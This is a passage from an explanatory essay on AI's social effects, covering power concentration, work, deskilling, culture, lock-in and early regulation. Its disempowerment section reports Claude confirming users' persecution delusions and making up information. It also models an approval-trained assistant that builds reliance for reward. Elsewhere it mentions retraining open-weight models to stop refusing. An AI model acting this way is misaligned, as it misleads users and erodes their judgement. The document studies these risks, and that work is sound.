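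Under this structure, shareholders who wanted faster growth could not force the company to abandon its safety rules, which would relieve some of the competitive pressure that leads firms to automate too much. But a very small group could change those rules, and outsiders could do little about it. Having two centres of power helps only if neither can easily override the other. By the constitution's own tests, the arrangement does well on openness, since Anthropic has published it, and on process, since nobody has to buy the shares. It does worse on accountability to anyone outside the company, although governments can still regulate Anthropic and customers can leave.

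### Competing developers and open-weight models

Competition may be better protection than relying on the right people to run one company. If several developers have equally capable models, a leader who plots with one company's AI will face opponents, journalists and judges who can use another's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread access further because no company or government can recall every copy. Askell and Carlsmith are fairly optimistic about a future in which power is spread about as widely as it is today, and would rather start from there than from a more centralised world, even one with appealing values.

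Open-weight models are a strong reason to doubt that one company will use its technical lead to take over, but this depends on how quickly technology advances. If the best open-weight models are six months behind the leading private ones, that may not matter much today. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the same six months would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. Anyone with a copy of a model also needs compute to run it. A government with a thousand times as much compute as its opponents could run a thousand times as many copies.

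Competition between developers does less to restrain someone who commands an army. If five companies supply the army with AI and all five models obey the commander, the commander still controls the whole army. Citizens with open-weight models would have excellent advice and might expose a plot earlier, but they would not have the army's weapons. The Germans who defeated Kapp's 1920 coup also lacked those weapons, and they won because he needed their work. Access to AI would not restore that advantage once a leader could manage without citizens' work.

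Wider access has its own dangers. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, if many people have AGI, any of them could try to use it to subjugate the rest. Their rivals could stop them if AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, but it may help attackers more.

Competition can also weaken refusal. A leader who wants an obedient model needs only one supplier willing to provide it, and developers who decline may lose business to competitors. A leader does not need a willing supplier if the model is open-weight, because anyone with its files and enough technical skill, including a government, can retrain it to stop refusing.

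## How work, skill and culture change for individuals

AI could change people's lives deeply even if nobody used it to seize power. An assistant that does exactly what people ask can take over work they valued doing, decisions they used to make, and conversations they used to have with friends. People would choose many of these changes themselves, one at a time, and might notice only much later what they had given up.

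### What a job provides besides income

In a recent American poll, 67 per cent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Researchers can test this belief because many people already live without jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, compares studies of unemployed people, retired people, lottery winners and others.

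The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts mainly because people run short of money and can no longer plan ahead. A study of unemployed Australians supports both views. Lack of money was the strongest predictor of how people felt, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. Contact with others mattered less than one might expect. European surveys show that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that they drop out of clubs and outings largely because they can't afford them.

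Losing a job involuntarily can do serious harm even in a country with generous welfare. After factory closures in Denmark, the death rate among workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the first year, and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Yet some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, because they have more leisure and many people don't enjoy working. They are still less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

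Retired people don't have jobs either, but over 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, 25 per cent felt worse and then recovered, and 5 per cent felt steadily better. It found no group that stayed worse off, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring. The 20 to 30 per cent who feel they had no choice about retiring do much worse. Early retirement also reduces cognitive ability, a decline that could easily go unnoticed in a survey of life satisfaction.

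Retired people may fare better than unemployed people because they chose to stop working, or because they have pensions and a career behind them. But when unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same. The only change is that nobody expects them to work any more. Part of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from the social norm that people should work. That norm might weaken if most people stopped working, but it would probably stay strong while AI replaced some workers and their neighbours kept their jobs.

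Money alone does not replace everything a job provides. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, a weekly payment of equal value, or neither. Work improved their psychological wellbeing much more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. An earlier version of the paper reported that cash alone brought no improvement and that work mainly benefited men. But Bangladesh bars these refugees from formal jobs, and many have little to do in the camps. Cash might do more for people who are free to travel, study or start a business.

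Between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners keep working, according to the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues cite. In one American study, the average prize was worth $7.2 million. Winners tend to use the money to work more flexibly, such as by reducing their hours or taking a few weeks of unpaid leave. This is good evidence that people value their jobs for more than the pay, but weaker evidence about a world of advanced AI, because the winners went back to employers who still needed them.

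Some of what a job provides is fairly easy to find elsewhere. In studies of older adults, one or two hours of volunteering a week was enough to bring measurable benefits, including a greater sense of purpose. Hobbies and exercise also help. Status is harder to replace because it depends on what other people think. Governments can create jobs that carry some status, as the Gulf states did for their citizens. Public-sector employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector ones, though they have also had better pay and lighter workloads. Men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American work programme of the 1930s, lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives.

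### Purpose when effort is no longer needed

A volunteer at a food bank is useful because the food bank is short of staff. If robots could run it better, the volunteer could still come in every week, but nobody would go hungry if the volunteer stayed at home. Studies of people without jobs cannot show how this would feel, because the people studied live in a world that still needs human effort.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a well-governed world with technology as advanced as it can be. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs, and people can fill their time with leisure. In deep redundancy, leisure loses much of its practical point too. A pill provides the benefits of exercise, software chooses better clothes than the shopper would, and a robot may be better than a parent at looking after a child. Anyone who does these things for the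 result has no reason to do them personally.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in wouldn't help. Other purposes may depend on social ties and traditions. If a woman promised her father that she would tend his grave herself, she can't keep the promise by sending a robot.

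John Danaher, another philosopher, welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks jobs give employers too much power over people and are becoming less secure. He worries more about automation in the rest of life. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the social problems, people may become passive beneficiaries with few achievements of their own. They could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher thinks this is less practical and less attractive than it looks. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and to communities of their own design. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

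One objection is that games are trivial, since nobody else benefits when a player overcomes an unnecessary obstacle. Suits worried about this, and his book *The Grasshopper* ends with a vision of people who vanish after learning that they have only been playing games. Chess offers some reassurance, because millions of people still study it and care about getting better even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

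But chess players live in a society that needs them for other things. Status in a game is also limited, because only one of two players can win, whereas a nurse and a plumber can both be useful. Cooperative projects such as choirs avoid this problem. The refugee experiment also partly supports Bostrom and Danaher, because the workers benefited from jobs that researchers had created, though the workers may have thought that somebody needed the results. Bostrom and Danaher also assume that everyone shares in the wealth, which will not happen automatically if most income goes to the owners of capital.

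### How often an assistant may weaken its user's judgement

People can also hand over decisions that they would do better to make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website from one week in December 2025. It calls a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to form less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

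The researchers could not see what users truly valued or what they did afterwards, so they mainly measured the *potential* for harm. A small Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm, and software grouped similar conversations so that nobody had to read them. In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases:

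| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of harm. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent for software development.

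Claude rarely pushed people into this. Users asked what to say to a partner, and Claude wrote a complete message that they sent unchanged. Others asked whether someone they knew was a bad person, and accepted the answer. In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting them.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. In 0.048 per cent, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message will not return to tell the chatbot.

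Users liked many of the conversations that put their judgement at risk. The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgements. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

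These figures are rough. On a test set, the larger Claude model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The model rated potential for false beliefs as moderate about five times as often as severe. If it rated just a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, more than half of the apparently severe cases would be mistakes. Mistakes in the other direction would hide severe cases. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

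### How reliance can grow with use

A person who is free to reject any piece of advice can still come to depend on the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later the driver follows every turn and could not find the way alone.

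Oberman's model represents reliance by a number, ε, which is the share of the time that a person simply does what the assistant advises. After each exchange it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice 10 per cent of the time after one exchange and 54 per cent after ten. Reliance eventually levels off at 67 per cent, where each message adds only as much as has faded since the last one.

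An assistant can end up encouraging reliance even if its developer only wanted users to be happy. Suppose the developer trains it to earn approval, and people who rely on it second-guess it less and rate it more highly. In Oberman's main example, reliance doesn't fade and the trade-off works like this:

1. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it loses 0.10 points of approval at once.
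2. It raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later exchange.
3. Approval counts for 5 per cent less with each exchange that passes. Fourteen later exchanges are then worth 0.097 points in total, and fifteen are worth 0.102.

An assistant that forgets the user after each session therefore gains from building reliance in a session of sixteen exchanges, but not in one of fifteen. An assistant that remembers people for years has a much stronger incentive to build it. Checking each message for harm would not reveal the problem, because every message can be harmless by itself.

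The model shows how reliance could grow, but its numbers do not come from measurements of real users. People do rate risky conversations highly, which fits the model's assumption about approval. However, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to turn people's preferences into a training signal. They used it to score alternative responses to 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement. Selecting the highest-scoring responses did not much change how common disempowering responses were. The incentive in real training may therefore be weaker than users' ratings suggest.

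People can also use advice without following it. A driver may infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead, then choose a different route. Oberman leaves out both this possibility and any loss of the driver's own skill. Including the loss of skill would make matters worse, because the driver still would not know the way after the assistant's memory was wiped.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

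The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in August 2025, compared how well 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

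That difference is serious for patients, but AI may not have caused it. The clinics did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the two groups may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors with almost twice as much work might miss more growths even if they had not come to depend on AI.

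A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
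|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their score was no different from before once adjusted for changes in their patients and other factors, although the unadjusted score was higher. The experienced doctors' score barely changed. The trial's results make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors in these clinics, but can't rule out a smaller one. The trial measured polyps by size rather than adenomas, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after losing the AI.

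Together, these studies do not establish whether a few months of AI assistance makes doctors worse. They cover only one visual skill, in people who had already learned it. Someone who trains with AI from the first day might never learn the skill. That may not matter while the AI works well, but hospitals also need doctors who can notice when it is wrong.

### AI-made culture and AI companions

Culture consists largely of ideas and habits that people pick up from one another. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as one of the systems people could gradually lose influence over. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, describes how that could happen in everyday life. AI can produce stories, songs and images so cheaply that human artists lose their audience. It can also choose which works people see, and take the place of the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe.

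Studies have found early signs that AI influences how people write and speak. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better, but those stories were also more like one another. Yakura and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that after ChatGPT's release, people giving recorded talks more often used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". Opinions could spread the same way, which would matter more than a change in vocabulary.

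OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, up from about 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. People usually discuss popular books and television programmes with each other, but an AI assistant can give similar answers to millions of people in private, so fewer of them may hear an objection.

Sahoo thinks cultural loss is especially dangerous because people might not notice it as they would notice losing a job. Someone whose tastes have changed simply likes different things. The users who kept giving high ratings to conversations that had misled them are a small example. But the same argument would apply to printing and television, which also changed what people wanted, and few would now undo those changes. If people's contentment can never count as evidence that a change was good, no cultural change could be shown to be good. A fairer test might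 be whether people can still find alternatives and would approve of the change if they knew how it happened.

AI companions change relationships more directly. In the Claude study, about 1 in 1,200 conversations showed severe emotional attachment, and users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Services that sell companionship probably have much higher rates, since their users are looking for it.

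Evidence on whether AI companions help lonely people is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Fang and colleagues (2025), in a four-week experiment with nearly a thousand people, found that those who used a chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. Lonelier people may have used it more, so this does not show that the chatbot made them lonelier. Both results could be true if a conversation makes someone feel better that evening but less inclined to call a friend the next day. Companions never need help, such as a lift to the airport or a visit in hospital, and people who get used to that may find friendship more of an effort.

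### Freedom, time and learning

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. When he became pope, he said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891). John Paul II continued that tradition in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), which taught that work matters first because a person does it, and only then because of what it produces. On that view, a society that gave people every comfort but no way to contribute would still be failing them. People who aren't religious can agree, and the refugees who offered to work for free might agree too.

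People can contribute without a job, as parents, carers and volunteers do, and many of them would do more if they had the time. The anthropologist David Graeber thought many paid jobs contribute very little. Chan and colleagues report that people who retire from physically demanding work with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. For them, the hope that automation will give people more purposeful lives is already realistic, provided they have enough money and choose to stop working.

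More productive machines may not give people more free time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would work about 15 hours a week within a century. Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as much as he expected, but full-time employees still work more than 30 hours a week. People have wanted more goods, and have competed for the kinds of homes and status that not everyone can have. The same competition could use up the time AI saves, unless people can choose shorter hours without falling behind.

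There is direct evidence that AI can improve learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. The gain could be very large, because few families could ever afford a private human tutor.

However, the tutor's design matters a great deal. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results, but did not improve them.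 Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, so students' preferences would be a poor guide for schools choosing which version to buy.

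## Why societies might steer early

A school that buys the wrong AI tutor can replace it the following year. Other decisions about AI are harder to undo, and many affect people who had no part in making them. The case for steering rests on three claims:

1. Some effects of AI fall on people who did not choose them.
2. Some of these effects become very costly or impossible to reverse.
3. Influence is cheapest before people have invested in one way of doing things and want to keep it.

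If all three are true, a society that waits may be unable to undo harm that it could have prevented with little effort. The claim about unchosen effects is the easiest to defend. Someone who never uses AI still has to look for work in a market where AI has made cover letters much less informative.

Agreements can also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all, so both could gain from promising to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to make the promise.

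Critics mostly attack an assumption behind the argument, which is that people can tell early enough what to prevent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why a technology's harmful effects are hard to avoid. People must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the harm is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

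Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but could not have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but changing cars means also changing the many things that depend on them. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

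Lead is a weaker example than it looks, because people had some of the necessary knowledge but did not act on it. Doctors publicly warned about leaded petrol in 1925, soon after it went on sale, but companies kept selling it for decades. One reason was undue reliance on a few experts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

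With AI, the time for easy changes may be short. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites this passage as its reason for studying early US hearings on AI.

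*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He gave up on prediction and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such decisions are quick to discover, do little damage in the meantime and are cheap to undo. He also recommended keeping several options open and being wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power and the space shuttle. Large AI data centres have them too, but a program that a hospital rents by the month does not.

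Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody could foresee smog in 1908, nobody could foresee the cost of monitoring it either. He therefore treats foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of the cars of that time. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) likewise suggests studying possible futures early and keeping regulation flexible.

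AI in 2026 is somewhere between Croy's two cars. Researchers can already measure how a chatbot affects exam results, but nobody has seen an economy in which machines can do every task.

### How early choices persist

Economists call an outcome path dependent if it depends on earlier events and not only on present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway tracks. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge for coal carts near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways still use it, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one. The gauge has lasted because new wheels have to fit the old track and each railway benefits from matching its neighbours.

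The economist Brian Arthur showed how a whole market could settle on the worse of two techniques. In the table, each number is what a technique is worth to a new user, given how many people have already adopted it:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user. Everyone therefore chooses A, even though B would be worth much more once it had 90 users.

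Arthur's figures also show that waiting makes it more expensive to influence which technology people adopt. Suppose a government pays people to choose B until B can compete without the payments, and the values rise evenly between the points in the table. If nobody has adopted A yet, the government has to pay 20 users a total of 63. If 90 people already use A, it has to pay 50 users a total of about 383, which is about six times as much.

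But a company that owned B could also afford to pay the 63, and would earn it back later. This is one reason Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck with avoidable mistakes. They accept that early choices persist and that people sometimes regret them, but they see no meaningful inefficiency if nobody could have known better at the time. The usual counterexample is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives despite a much faster rival, the Dvorak layout. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis traced the dramatic claims for Dvorak to dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 6 per cent at most.

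Puffert replies that people usually have poor foresight about new technologies, so they can settle on the wrong one before learning how good the alternatives are. But officials may know no more than investors, so path dependence is a poor reason for a government to pick technique B and a better reason to keep B available until people know more. Path dependence also affects who gains, which Liebowitz and Margolis leave out of their classification. A market can settle on an efficient standard that makes one company rich at its customers' expense.

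### Could AGI make institutions permanent?

People can escape most historical cases of lock-in eventually, if only because rulers die and new technologies replace old ones. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions and values last far longer. They consider a feature of society locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible than before. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A dominant government could proceed as follows:

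1. It trains an AGI system to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It makes all military and police robots obey that constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

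Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

A regime would not need all this at the start. Suppose it can secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime had a 90 per cent chance of securing each period, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of securing ten in a row, which would add up to more than 10,000 years. This result depends mostly on the assumption that each period can be twice as long as the last, which no past regime has come close to achieving.

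MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles, so past flux does not show that the effects of anyone's choices will eventually wash out. Much of that flux came from mortal rulers, disloyal subordinates, foreign rivals and new inventions, and advanced technology might remove each of these. Permanent rule could then become possible, but only if the AI keeps following its instructions for centuries and no rival power interferes. Forethought's essay, citing a forecasting website, puts the chance of AGI this century at about 90 per cent, but the chance that someone would then achieve permanent rule is much harder to estimate.

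Better control of AI makes this kind of lock-in easier, including for people with good intentions, who could make their own mistakes permanent.

### Which problems can wait for wiser AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments whose handling will greatly affect how good life is, now and in the future. Their list includes new weapons, concentrated power, the rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. They estimate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Some of the challenges are opportunities, such as sharing enormous wealth or using AI to negotiate agreements that people could not reach without it.

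MacAskill and Moorhouse would start work early on a problem if it may arrive before AI can help with it, if the opportunity to deal with it will pass, or if early work would bring AI's help sooner or to more people. They accept that some work can wait. A sceptic might go further and say that people should make sure superintelligent AI is aligned, then let it solve everything else.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
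|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | Later AI would soon outdo the early work, which helps only until then |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though some people should gain expertise |
| Seizures of power | No | Whoever seizes power first may control the later AI |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Settling other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree to hold off | Later AI could help them decide how to share |

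Precedents can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major international agreement on space stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and officials need years to learn a subject, so work on a problem may have to begin long before it appears.

This test is useful because it separates urgent problems from merely important ones. But if AI obeys its operators, leaving a decision to later AI means leaving it to whoever commands that AI, so it is especially unwise to postpone questions about power. The test is also easy to abuse, since anyone who wants a rule passed quickly can claim that time is running out. People who claim this should have to show what will make change harder later, such as a long contract or a treaty about to take effect.

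### When an early rule is worth the risk

Suppose a government is considering a rule on a new use of AI. There is a 50 per cent chance that the rule is wrong, in which case it does 2 units of damage before the government repeals it, so the expected damage from acting is 1 unit. If the government waits, a harmful practice may become entrenched and do 20 units of damage. Assuming the rule would prevent this, acting is better if the risk of entrenchment is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 20 is 1.

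Now suppose a wrong rule would itself become entrenched and cost 20. The expected cost of acting rises to 10, so the government should act only if the risk is above 50 per cent. Other changes to the example matter too:

| The early rule | Act if the risk of entrenched harm is above |
|---|---|
| Is easy to repeal | 5% |
| Is easy to repeal, but prevents the harm only half the time | 10% |
| Is easy to repeal, but delays benefits worth 4 | 25% |
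| Becomes entrenched if it is wrong | 50% |

Early rules should therefore be reversible where possible. In the example, reversibility reduces the loss caused by a wrong rule from 20 to 2, so it is worth up to 9 if the chance of error is 50 per cent, but only up to 0.9 if the chance is 5 per cent. This supports Croy's point that people need at least a rough forecast to know how much flexibility to build in.

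The risk in the table is the chance that harm becomes entrenched before anyone stops it. Good monitoring lowers that risk and so strengthens the case for waiting. Rules can also become hard to remove, even when the law makes repeal easy, because some people benefit from them. For example, a company that has paid for an expensive licence may lobby to keep the licensing system because it deters competitors.

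### Objections to steering

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it all. Prices let people respond to what others know without anyone understanding the whole economy. A ministry that tried to decide which jobs AI should do would probably make many mistakes.

Even a single company can have this problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a risk-scoring system in which the step that processes people's addresses lets the demographics of their neighbourhoods affect their scores. The engineer who knows about this considers it a routine technical detail, not a question of fairness. A distant regulator is even less likely to notice it. Prices may not reveal it either, because the people with unfair scores are often not the company's customers.

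Hayek's argument is strong against detailed plans but much weaker against general rules. He accepted limits on working hours and restrictions on poisonous substances. Collingridge also distrusted grand plans, and followed the political scientist Charles Lindblom in preferring small changes. Genus and Stirling explain that Lindblom wanted the people affected to keep adjusting to one another, because this helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning.

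Opponents of steering can also point to early fears that look foolish now. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited its speed to four miles an hour. Parliament did not exempt light cars from such rules until 1896. By contrast, biologists' precautions over genetic engineering did limited damage because they were easy to relax. The biologists paused some experiments in 1974, agreed on precautions the next year, and later loosened them as the dangers proved smaller than many had feared.

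AI may be harder to handle than those experiments. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood the cause, or when the risk came from research itself. They have struggled with broad, vaguely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology. Most of AI's structural effects match the difficult cases.

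Delaying a technology can also cause deaths. If a medical AI system would save 10,000 lives a year, holding it back for two years would mean 20,000 preventable deaths. Croy makes a related point about the search for a cure for AIDS, where speed may matter more than keeping every option open. Caution can save lives too. In 1960, an American regulator refused to approve thalidomide without more evidence, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. The harm from delay justifies treating a cancer test differently from an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't justify leaving both alone.

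Finally, it is unclear who has the right to choose for everyone, including foreigners and people not yet born. Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who is affected, or how weaker groups could influence the outcome. If everyone affected by AI had a veto, someone would probably block every decision.

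Leaving AI alone doesn't solve this problem, because company executives and investors would make many of the choices without asking anyone else. An elected government has a better claim to decide, at least for its own citizens. But its claim is weakest when the decision is permanent, because later voters cannot reverse that decision. The objection is therefore another reason to prefer reversible rules, and a very strong reason not to lock in anybody's values.

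### Wages and reform in the industrial revolution

Both supporters and opponents of steering can find evidence in the industrial revolution. When machines made yarn cheap, the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth benefited. Factories then adopted weaving machines, and the weavers' pay and working conditions got worse (MIT Stone Center, *Industrial Revolution and AI*, 2026). The economist David Ricardo had thought machines would necessarily benefit workers, but changed his mind after seeing this. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

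A widely used set of estimates shows a similar delay for British workers as a whole:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30 per cent higher in 1840. Newer estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts suggest a much smaller gap. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, reports his finding that wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. On those figures, wages would have been less than 4 per cent higher if they had kept up, and workers gained little mainly because there was little extra output to share. But workers in a particular trade could still have been ruined even if the average gap was small.

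Reform came slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament did not create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833, when it also banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. By then, two generations of children had worked in the mills without any say in the matter. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours' work a day in 1847, gave many urban working men the vote in 1867, and made trade unions clearly legal in 1871.

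The government had also intervened on the employers' side through the Combination Acts, which from 1799 to 1824 prohibited workers from joining together to demand better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity probably won't raise pay unless workers have enough power to bargain for part of the gains. Parliament could have repealed the Combination Acts earlier without predicting anything about machines. The two economists now want governments to act deliberately to spread the benefits of AI, according to Knowable Magazine.

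However, wages began to catch up around 1840, well before most working men could vote or unions had secure legal status, so those reforms cannot explain the start of the improvement. Faster productivity growth probably mattered more. If Parliament had protected handlooms in 1810, it might have spared the weavers but delayed the growth that later raised most people's wages. Parliament was also unlikely to protect them, since few workers could vote.

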